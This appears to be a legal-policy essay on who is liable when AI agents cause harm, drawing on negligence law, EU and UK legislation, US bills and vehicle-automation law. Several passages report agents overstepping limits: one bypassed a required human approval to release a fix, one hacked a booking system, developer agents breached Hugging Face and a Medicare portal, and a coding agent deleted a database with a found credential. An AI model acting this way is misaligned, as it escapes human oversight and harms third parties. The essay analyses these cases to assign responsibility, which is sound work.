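That depends on how broadly a court defines the type of harm. "Financial loss" includes nearly everything that can go wrong with a trading agent. "Loss from theft" is narrower, and a company might have had no reason to expect it. The paper acknowledges that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it occurs.

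The Taskforce's wording also doesn't quite match the distinction, because its test is whether *acts* of the kind in question were unforeseeable. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce was discussing whether an AI's autonomous act could break the chain of causation between a company's conduct and the harm, as a criminal's decision to stab someone usually breaks the chain between the knife maker's conduct and the injury. An operator could therefore admit that financial loss was foreseeable and still argue that it isn't liable because theft by its agent was too extraordinary. A court could reject this argument by describing the kind of act broadly, for example as "making unauthorised payments".

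### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

Some members of the Singapore group went further, arguing that agents are well known to do unexpected things, so a company that builds or runs one has arguably foreseen such behavior and accepted the risk. On this view, a company that gives its agent more autonomy, for example with a tool for browsing the web, may be accepting more of it.

A real incident the group discussed shows the argument's appeal. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, but the head of engineering had to approve the fix before release. He was off work and in a different time zone, so the agent found a way around the requirement and released the fix. The company might not have predicted the workaround, but it had given the agent a goal and an obstacle, and it isn't very surprising that the agent treated the requirement as something to get past.

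Without this argument, a company could also benefit from running a more erratic agent by saying that each new failure was a surprise, and the law shouldn't reward that.

But the argument goes too far if it makes every harm foreseeable simply because agents are unpredictable. An operator would then be liable for whatever its agent did, no matter how careful the operator had been about the risks it could identify. A legislature might sensibly choose strict liability, but it should do so openly. IMDA's paper discusses a hypothetical personal assistant that hacks a cloud provider, and suggests that foreseeability would probably remain an issue there unless someone could define the type of harm.

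The argument is stronger for known kinds of failure than for unpredictability in general. The hypothetical retailer knows that its agent can pay the wrong person or apply the wrong returns period, so it can't call either a surprise. It might have a better defence if the agent broke into a courier's computer to confirm a delivery. That defence gets weaker as operators learn about incidents elsewhere. After the PocketOS incident, it is difficult to argue that nobody could expect a coding agent to find a stored credential and use it to delete a database.

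A more capable agent with more tools can still cause new kinds of harm that its operator did not anticipate, even if a long record makes its usual errors easy to foresee.

### When another precaution is worth its cost

Once harm is foreseeable and the operator owes a duty of care, the operator has to take reasonable precautions against it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with no one on board. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

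*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, the right comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it would prevent. English courts weigh similar considerations but don't usually do the calculation.

Suppose each serious error by the invented refund agent causes a £500 loss. For £300 a day, the retailer could add a check that halves the number of serious errors.

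| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Expected serious errors a day | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected loss a day | £100 | £1,000 |
| Expected loss the check would prevent | £50 | £500 |
| Cost of the check | £300 | £300 |
| Does the formula require it? | No | Yes |

Although each action is now safer, the retailer has to take more care. At the new error rate, the check becomes worthwhile once the agent takes more than 12,000 actions a day.

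The check would prevent £500 of losses a day for £300, so the retailer has no excuse for leaving it out, even if customers are already much better off than when staff did this work. That improvement is a good reason to use the agent, but the formula compares the agent with the check to the agent without it.

The result is different for precautions that add a cost to every action, such as having a person look at each refund. If a quick review costs 10p per action and halves the error rate, the formula requires it for the old agent, where halving the error rate saved an average of 25p per action. The formula doesn't require it for the new agent, where the saving is only 2.5p. The case for having people review every action therefore weakens as the agent improves. Higher volume strengthens the case for checks with a fixed cost, such as software that compares each decision with the returns policy.

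The formula's result is only as reliable as the figures put into it. An average of two errors a day could mean a steady trickle or sixty errors in one morning, and a cluster like that could cost more than £500 per error if it overwhelmed the staff who put things right. A customer left without money for the weekend may also lose more than the amount of her refund. And the formula applies to negligence, so the retailer can't use it to refuse refunds it owes on the grounds that checking them would be expensive.

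The available technology also affects what counts as reasonable. The Taskforce says professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. By the same reasoning, an operator that keeps running an old agent when it could cheaply switch to a much safer one may eventually be negligent.

### What a good track record changes

IMDA's group suggested that when an agent does something unforeseeable, one relevant consideration is whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. A good track record helps the operator show that it was. If the invented retailer has independently checked 30,000 of the agent's refunds and found no serious errors, it can explain why it let the agent handle the next one alone. Its explanation would be much weaker if it had relied on the supplier's sales presentation instead.

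But a record is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. Thirty thousand refunds for broken zips are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a new promotion, and a change of model may make the record less relevant. A record with errors can also count against the operator. If the retailer sued its supplier, a court could reduce the retailer's damages for ignoring the supplier's warnings or not intervening when errors first appeared. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce as giving both as examples of contributory negligence, meaning fault on the claimant's side.

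A record of being nearly always right also makes it more reasonable for customers to rely on the agent. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe Air Canada's chatbot. If the retailer's agent wrongly tells a customer that she has another month to return a coat, and she misses the deadline as a result, the agent's record makes it harder for the retailer to argue that she should have checked.

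A disclaimer might help the retailer a little. The Taskforce thinks a company is less likely to be responsible for a chatbot's statement if the company clearly labels it as AI-generated and unreviewed. But courts are likely to attribute statements to a business that presents its chatbot as speaking with its authority. A retailer that puts an agent in charge of refunds has given customers good reason to think the agent speaks for it.

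## When the developer or supplier answers

The invented retailer can't retrain the model behind its refund agent. If the model tends to apply the legal time limit for returns instead of the retailer's longer one, the retailer can reword its instructions or add a check, but only the developer can change the tendency itself. This is the main reason to make developers and suppliers answer for more as models choose more of the steps.

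### How far upstream responsibility should go

An Australian user asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The user chose the goal, but he didn't ask for hacking and may not have known his agent could do it. The developer had a better chance of finding out because it can test a model before release. A fix to the model also reaches every customer at once.

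Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, reaches a similar conclusion by treating agents as products. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that if a company builds an agent recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, encouraged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable.

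The main argument against holding the developer responsible is that it doesn't know what the operator will do with the model. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compares a model to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb, so Ng would regulate the blender rather than the motor. Likewise, a developer that sells access to its model may not know whether the operator will use it to answer customers or to manage a live database, or which credentials the operator will leave unsecured.

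Ng's comparison of a model to a motor works better for a bare model than for a finished agent, because a company that sells the model together with its control loop and tools is selling the blender. Ng was also writing about deliberate misuse of technology, whereas the man who wanted a fitness class seems to have had no bad intentions. And unlike an agent, a motor can't find a way around a restriction by itself.

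The case for holding the developer or supplier responsible is strong when the failure would be wrong in almost any use. For example, a developer can train an agent not to break into a gym's booking system without knowing anything about gyms. The case is fairly weak when the failure depends on the particular use, such as misstating a retailer's returns period, because only the retailer knows what it has promised its customers.

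It is often unclear whether the user or the supplier is responsible for a failure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discusses a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. She could have named a price, and the supplier could have made the agent ask for one. As models get better at working out what people mean, it becomes more reasonable for her to leave the price out, and a supplier that advertises this ability will find it harder to blame her.

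### Defects of design and warning

Product liability traditionally recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked bolt. Such defects rarely matter for software because the copies are identical, so most disputes about agents would concern design or warnings.

Under the American Law Institute's influential restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. (Some US courts instead ask what an ordinary consumer would expect.) The restatement's test favours developers over suppliers. To prove that a model's design was defective, a claimant might have to show that different training would have prevented the error without causing worse ones elsewhere. An alternative control loop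 is much easier to propose. For instance, the supplier of the invented refund agent could have added, at very little cost, a rule that compares the purchase date with the returns period.

A warning is defective if reasonable instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Suppose the supplier tells the retailer that the checking model catches 90% of errors, but the supplier knows that it misses half of the main model's own errors. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help the retailer decide which refunds to send to the clerk. Even a good warning usually doesn't excuse a danger that the supplier could easily have designed out.

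Courts are still deciding whether these rules apply to AI. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of a hiring tool could be liable for discrimination as the employer's legal agent. Both rulings let claims proceed without deciding whether the company was liable.

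In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. It is doubtful whether software that a retailer uses over the internet qualifies.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A substantially modified product can count as new, so a big enough upgrade after that date may bring an older agent under the new rules.

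Liability under the Directive is strict, but the injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, and any ability to keep learning. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so releasing a stronger model doesn't by itself make the older one defective.

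The Directive treats the supplier as the manufacturer of the agent and the developer as the manufacturer of a component, the model. If the supplier built a defective model into the agent, the injured person can claim against either. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

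Claimants usually struggle with proof, and the Directive helps them in several ways. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. In a case about an agent, the claimant would probably ask first for its logs and test results. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

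The Directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to blame changes after the sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under its control. The ability to send updates counts as control, so a supplier that runs its agent in the cloud almost always has it. The maker of Matthias's lift blamed settings that had changed since installation, and that argument would be weak under these rules.

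Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, it doesn't cover defects a developer missed by skipping tests. It might cover a new capability that no existing test could detect, but it would not cover a well-known tendency to make certain mistakes. Member states may remove this defence.

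Despite all this, the Directive is not very important for agents, because it does not cover the harm they usually do. Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses. The examples below are invented except for PocketOS, an American company included only to illustrate the rule.

| Harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A home-care agent orders the wrong medicine and the patient falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
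| A personal assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| A refund agent refuses a valid claim | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A bank blocks a stranger's card after a false fraud report | No, for the same reason |
| An agent deletes a company's bookings, as at PocketOS | No, because a company can't claim and the data was professional |

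The refused customer can still rely on her contract, but the stranger usually has to prove carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make carelessness easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When an operator becomes a provider

Responsibility can also move downstream when an operator changes what it bought. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, an operator takes over those duties if it does any of the following:

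- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The hypothetical retailer could rewrite its refund agent's instructions every week and remain an operator. But if it used the same agent to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet the Act's requirements for technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment, even though it didn't build the product.

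A better model can have the same effect. Suppose a bank replaces the model in the agent that assesses its customers' credit. The change is a substantial modification if it wasn't planned for in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. In that case, the bank would have to show that the whole system complies, even if the new model is more accurate.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, though it must still supply information and reasonable technical access. It does not have this duty if it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Operators should therefore check for such a statement before using an agent for a new purpose.

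An operator is much less likely to become the provider of the underlying model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that this happens when someone modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train it originally, which few retailers could afford.

Article 25 allocates regulatory duties, and the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It doesn't decide who compensates a victim, but the Product Liability Directive has a similar rule. Under that rule, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer.

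### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a narrower American proposal on 1 October 2026. Their AI Agent Accountability Act covers only hacking, so it wouldn't affect a refund agent that misreads a returns policy. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright points out that either is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

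MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, describes different liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

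The developer's test is close to negligence, although it could lead to a conviction. What the developer knew also becomes easier to prove as models improve, because a developer whose own tests show that its model is good at hacking plainly has reason to know. The operator's test depends on whose recklessness counts. MeriTalk's summary attributes it to the agent, but software can't be reckless in the usual legal sense of a person knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Hawley had earlier written, more clearly, that the law should "make users liable when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Under that version, an operator that bought a reputable agent and gave it modest permissions should face little risk of liability.

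RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the bill to making car manufacturers liable when robbers use their cars to get away. That objection is reasonable when a user tells an agent to break into something, but it doesn't fit the fitness class, where apparently nobody told the agent to hack, or incidents in which the developer was running the agent. The piece also argues that heavy liability would slow American companies in competing with China. Several Republican senators made a similar point at the hearing, but they didn't show how much a duty to take reasonable safeguards would slow anyone down.

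The criminal penalties raise a more serious problem. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful, but also noted that recklessness is enough under some statutes. Imprisoning someone for what she merely had reason to know would be harsh, especially if several hundred people at her company worked on the model. The case for making the company pay compensation on the same evidence is much stronger.

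The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that the senators had introduced it, while MeriTalk reports only that they announced it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among the proposals the next Congress may consider, alongside Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

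Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so an override would require many Republicans to side with Hawley.

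### Terms that make the customer responsible

While legislators discuss moving liability towards developers, some developers are using contracts to shift it to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Meanwhile, AI executives signed a document at the White House in September stating that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

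If the retailer loses money on wrong refunds and tries to recover it from the provider, the provider will cite a term like this. Commercial software terms often also limit damages to the fees the customer has paid, and the retailer could easily owe more for one morning of errors than it paid for a year's use of the agent. Some terms require the customer to reimburse the provider for claims by other people.

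Such terms have some justification, because the retailer decides what the agent may do, and a provider with a million customers can't inspect each one's returns policy. But the words "solely responsible" cover both badly written instructions and faults in the model that the customer could never have found. A provider that faces no claims for those model faults also has less reason to fix them.

The contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. The stranger whose card the hypothetical agent reported as stolen can still sue the developer, and the developer can't use the retailer's agreement to the terms as a defense. Her claim might fail because the developer owed her no duty of care. If she won, the developer might be able to recover the money from the retailer, provided the retailer had promised to reimburse it. That promise wouldn't affect her right to compensation.

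Legislation also limits what the parties can agree. The Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses it negligently causes only if the term is reasonable. Some international contracts, which can include those with American providers, fall outside that Act. In the US, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". A contract also can't remove a regulator's powers or protect anyone from prosecution.

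### Developers that run their own agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had trained the models, built the loop, set the tasks and decided how to isolate the agents from the outside world. It knew exactly how the models were being used, so it can't make the usual argument against upstream responsibility, that the developer doesn't know the use. Hugging Face was a third party and hadn't agreed to any of this.

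OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, which it attributed to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (quoted by Dickinson Wright). This may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the agents could reach another company's systems. Keith's panel asked whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment properly, monitored the agents and acted quickly enough once it discovered what they were doing.

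Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate hearing that agents work so fast and do so much that people often can't supervise them in detail. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If Painter is right, it would be unfair to blame an OpenAI employee for failing to notice a particular action. It makes much more sense to blame the company for deciding to run so many agents with inadequate barriers.

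OpenAI published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. It says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has since sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the case. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for a temporary injunction.

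In the California claim, state law bars OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, but the claimant may still have to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed the computers. The computer-crime statute also gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the affected computers who suffered a loss, so a nonprofit may struggle to qualify unless its own computers were affected.

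Product liability law would help Hugging Face even less. The model mainly involved was for internal research, so OpenAI hadn't sold it to anyone, and Hugging Face isn't a natural person who could claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Negligence seems the better route, although Hugging Face would have to prove a duty of care and a loss the law compensates.

The Medicare incident also raises the question of how soon a developer must tell the victims. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent saw patient-level records.

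According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after learning of it. It sent the message to an email address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency didn't read it for almost 36 hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the notification.

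The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. But they could hardly have acted in the twelve weeks before the email, when only OpenAI could have known about the incident.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that OpenAI should have handled its response better (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). Altman didn't attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By then OpenAI had explained itself and apologised, which is a large part of accountability, but it had not paid a penalty, and HeadTopics reports that nobody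 expects it to.

HeadTopics also reports that the agent broke no current law, but that is not settled. The Australian Federal Police did not investigate, on the narrower ground that nobody had formally reported a crime, and no court has considered whether OpenAI committed one.

Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, concludes that nobody can yet say who is liable for such a breach. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic said it had found no unauthorised interactions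 with Australian government systems, but this finding came from its own review of its transcripts.

"Misconfigured" at least implies a human error, because somebody set up the test, though that isn't always the developer. When a developer asks an outside evaluator to test its model, the evaluator may build the test environment and decide what it connects to. The evaluator is then the operator during the test and should answer for any gap in the barriers. The developer should still answer for what it supplied, especially if it removed the model's usual safeguards for the test, and for telling the evaluator what the model could do. If each assumes that the other has checked the internet connection, both are at fault.

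The Medicare incident has had more effect on planned legislation than on OpenAI. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans mandatory safety standards, a new regulator and compulsory incident reporting, with legislation due in 2027. Until then, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

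The Australian government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. It would cover developers that didn't take reasonable precautions, according to Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 has a similar offence, which a company commits if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that its directors knew. But that offence depends on a person having committed bribery. When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no person who committed an offence, so the Australian law would have to specify which acts by software count and what precautions a developer should have taken against them.

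## How vehicle law moved responsibility from driver to company

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out which acts by a car's software count as wrongs and who should have prevented them. It relieves a person of responsibility because a machine has taken over her task, although most of the Act isn't in force yet. Without such a law, American prosecutors charged only the human driver after one crash, and a jury divided the fault between the driver and the manufacturer after another.

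### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to step in at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Can stop watching, but must take over when asked |
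| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe how the driving is divided between the person and the car, not how well the car drives. Even if a level 2 car rarely makes a mistake, its driver still has to watch the road. The levels are not legal rules. The important step for responsibility is from level 2 to level 3, where the person may stop watching.

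### The self-driving test

The 2024 Act doesn't use the SAE numbers, but it draws a line in much the same place. The government can authorise a car only if it passes the self-driving test, meaning it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This definition is much narrower than the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's use of the word, and it excludes level 2 cars however good they are.

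The car needs an acceptable standard of safety and an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must set out principles for judging this, with the aim that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since that driver may be tired or distracted. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the draft principles describe how a car should behave and don't set numerical targets.

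A car passes the test only for particular places and circumstances. It might pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for country lanes in snow. The authorisation must specify these conditions, identify the self-driving feature, and explain how to switch it on and off. Limiting approval to specific conditions makes it harder for a company to rely on a good record from somewhere else. The London Assembly's transport committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

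### The company behind the car

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. It has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test, so it can't blame a fault on an update made after the sale.

Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control, assuming that nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. Courts could use a similar test if they extended vicarious liability to AI agents.

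The company faces regulatory sanctions rather than simply taking on the driver's criminal liability. If its car runs a red light, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the Act also provides for compliance notices, redress notices and fines. Prison is mostly a penalty for hiding risks. Someone who gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it has required, can be imprisoned for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

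The company may have to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it provides. That person could become a moral crumple zone, but the company needs her consent, and she has a defence if she took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they agreed to a false statement or knowingly allowed it.

### The person in the driver's seat

Suppose a woman is reading her email on the motorway while her authorised car drives itself. The car changes lanes without enough room and hits a van. The Act calls her the "user-in-charge", meaning someone in the car who could take control but isn't controlling it. If she had been driving, the police might have charged her with careless driving. Under the Act, she hasn't committed an offence, because a user-in-charge isn't liable for offences that arise from the way the car drove itself.

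Her immunity has limits. She must still be sober and licensed, pay any tolls, and take responsibility for where the car is parked if she leaves it. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself outside the authorised conditions. A person also commits a new offence by switching on self-driving when a careful user would see that the car is in a dangerous state.

If the car needs her to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The government's rules must aim to ensure that:

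- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled people
- she has long enough to prepare and take control
- the car continues to drive safely and legally in the meantime
- the car alerts her again when her time is up
- the car copes safely if she still hasn't taken over

Once the time runs out, she has the same responsibility as an ordinary driver. But the rules require the car to cope safely even then, and if it fails to, she keeps her immunity for what results. So the company has to plan for a user who has fallen asleep. The aircraft autopilot standard that Elish criticised required only a set amount of notice.

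The Act also protects someone who takes over too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the woman grabs the wheel one second before her car hits the van. She isn't guilty if the car's earlier driving caused the collision, unless she then drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have. In criminal proceedings, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time, so she may need the car's records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that access to this data will be a major issue for insurers too.

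### Cars with nobody in charge

Some authorised cars will have no one on board who could take over. A licensed operator must oversee each journey these cars make, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Running such a car without a licensed operator will be an offence, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

A business that runs a fleet also remains responsible for ordinary maintenance. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a self-driving lorry that returns to the depot with mud over a sensor. Nobody checks the sensor, and the lorry leaves again and fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would ask whether the driving system malfunctioned and why anyone let the lorry leave.

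### The insurer pays first

The 2024 Act's immunity concerns offences, while the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 determines who compensates the van driver. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, who can include the user-in-charge. The van driver has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

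There are exceptions. The woman can't claim for her own injuries if the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate. The insurer can also refuse to pay the policyholder if she failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The van driver would still be compensated.

The arrangement spares him a technical argument with a car company that has better lawyers and all the data. It works partly because motor insurance is already compulsory. It covers injury and property damage, whereas AI agents more often cause purely financial losses.

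### How much of the Act is in force

By June 2026, the self-driving test, the company's duties, operator licensing and the user-in-charge's immunity were not yet in force. The government can't authorise any cars until Parliament approves the safety principles. In October techUK reported that the government still had to analyse responses to its draft, and expected another consultation around the turn of the year. The *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to bring the whole Act into effect in 2027.

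A few parts of the law are in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's notice on Part 5. Companies have been testing cars in London and hope to carry passengers there, but they need a government permit and Transport for London's consent. A permit isn't an authorisation under the self-driving test, so it doesn't provide the user-in-charge's immunity.

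The 2018 Act is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026), but it applies only to vehicles the government has officially recognised as self-driving. For now, a British driver whose car steers itself is responsible for how it drives.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez's job in the driver's seat was to watch the road and intervene if the system failed. Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* that federal investigators found Vasquez had been watching television on her phone.

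Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber faced no criminal charges because an Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for holding it criminally liable. The company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

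The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates serious accidents, gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its test drivers. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and didn't predict her path correctly. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

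Vasquez was in some ways better placed to intervene than the clerk at the invented retailer, because she could see the road herself and had a brake. She had been looking at her phone instead of doing her job, so it is reasonable to blame her. But her inattention doesn't explain why Uber left one person alone for hours to supervise a car that rarely needed her, and the criminal case never tested the company's choices.

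Uber was relying on Vasquez to monitor the Volvo and intervene, so the car wasn't travelling autonomously in the UK Act's sense, though news reports described it as fully autonomous. Under the Act, she wouldn't have had the user-in-charge's immunity.

### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road.

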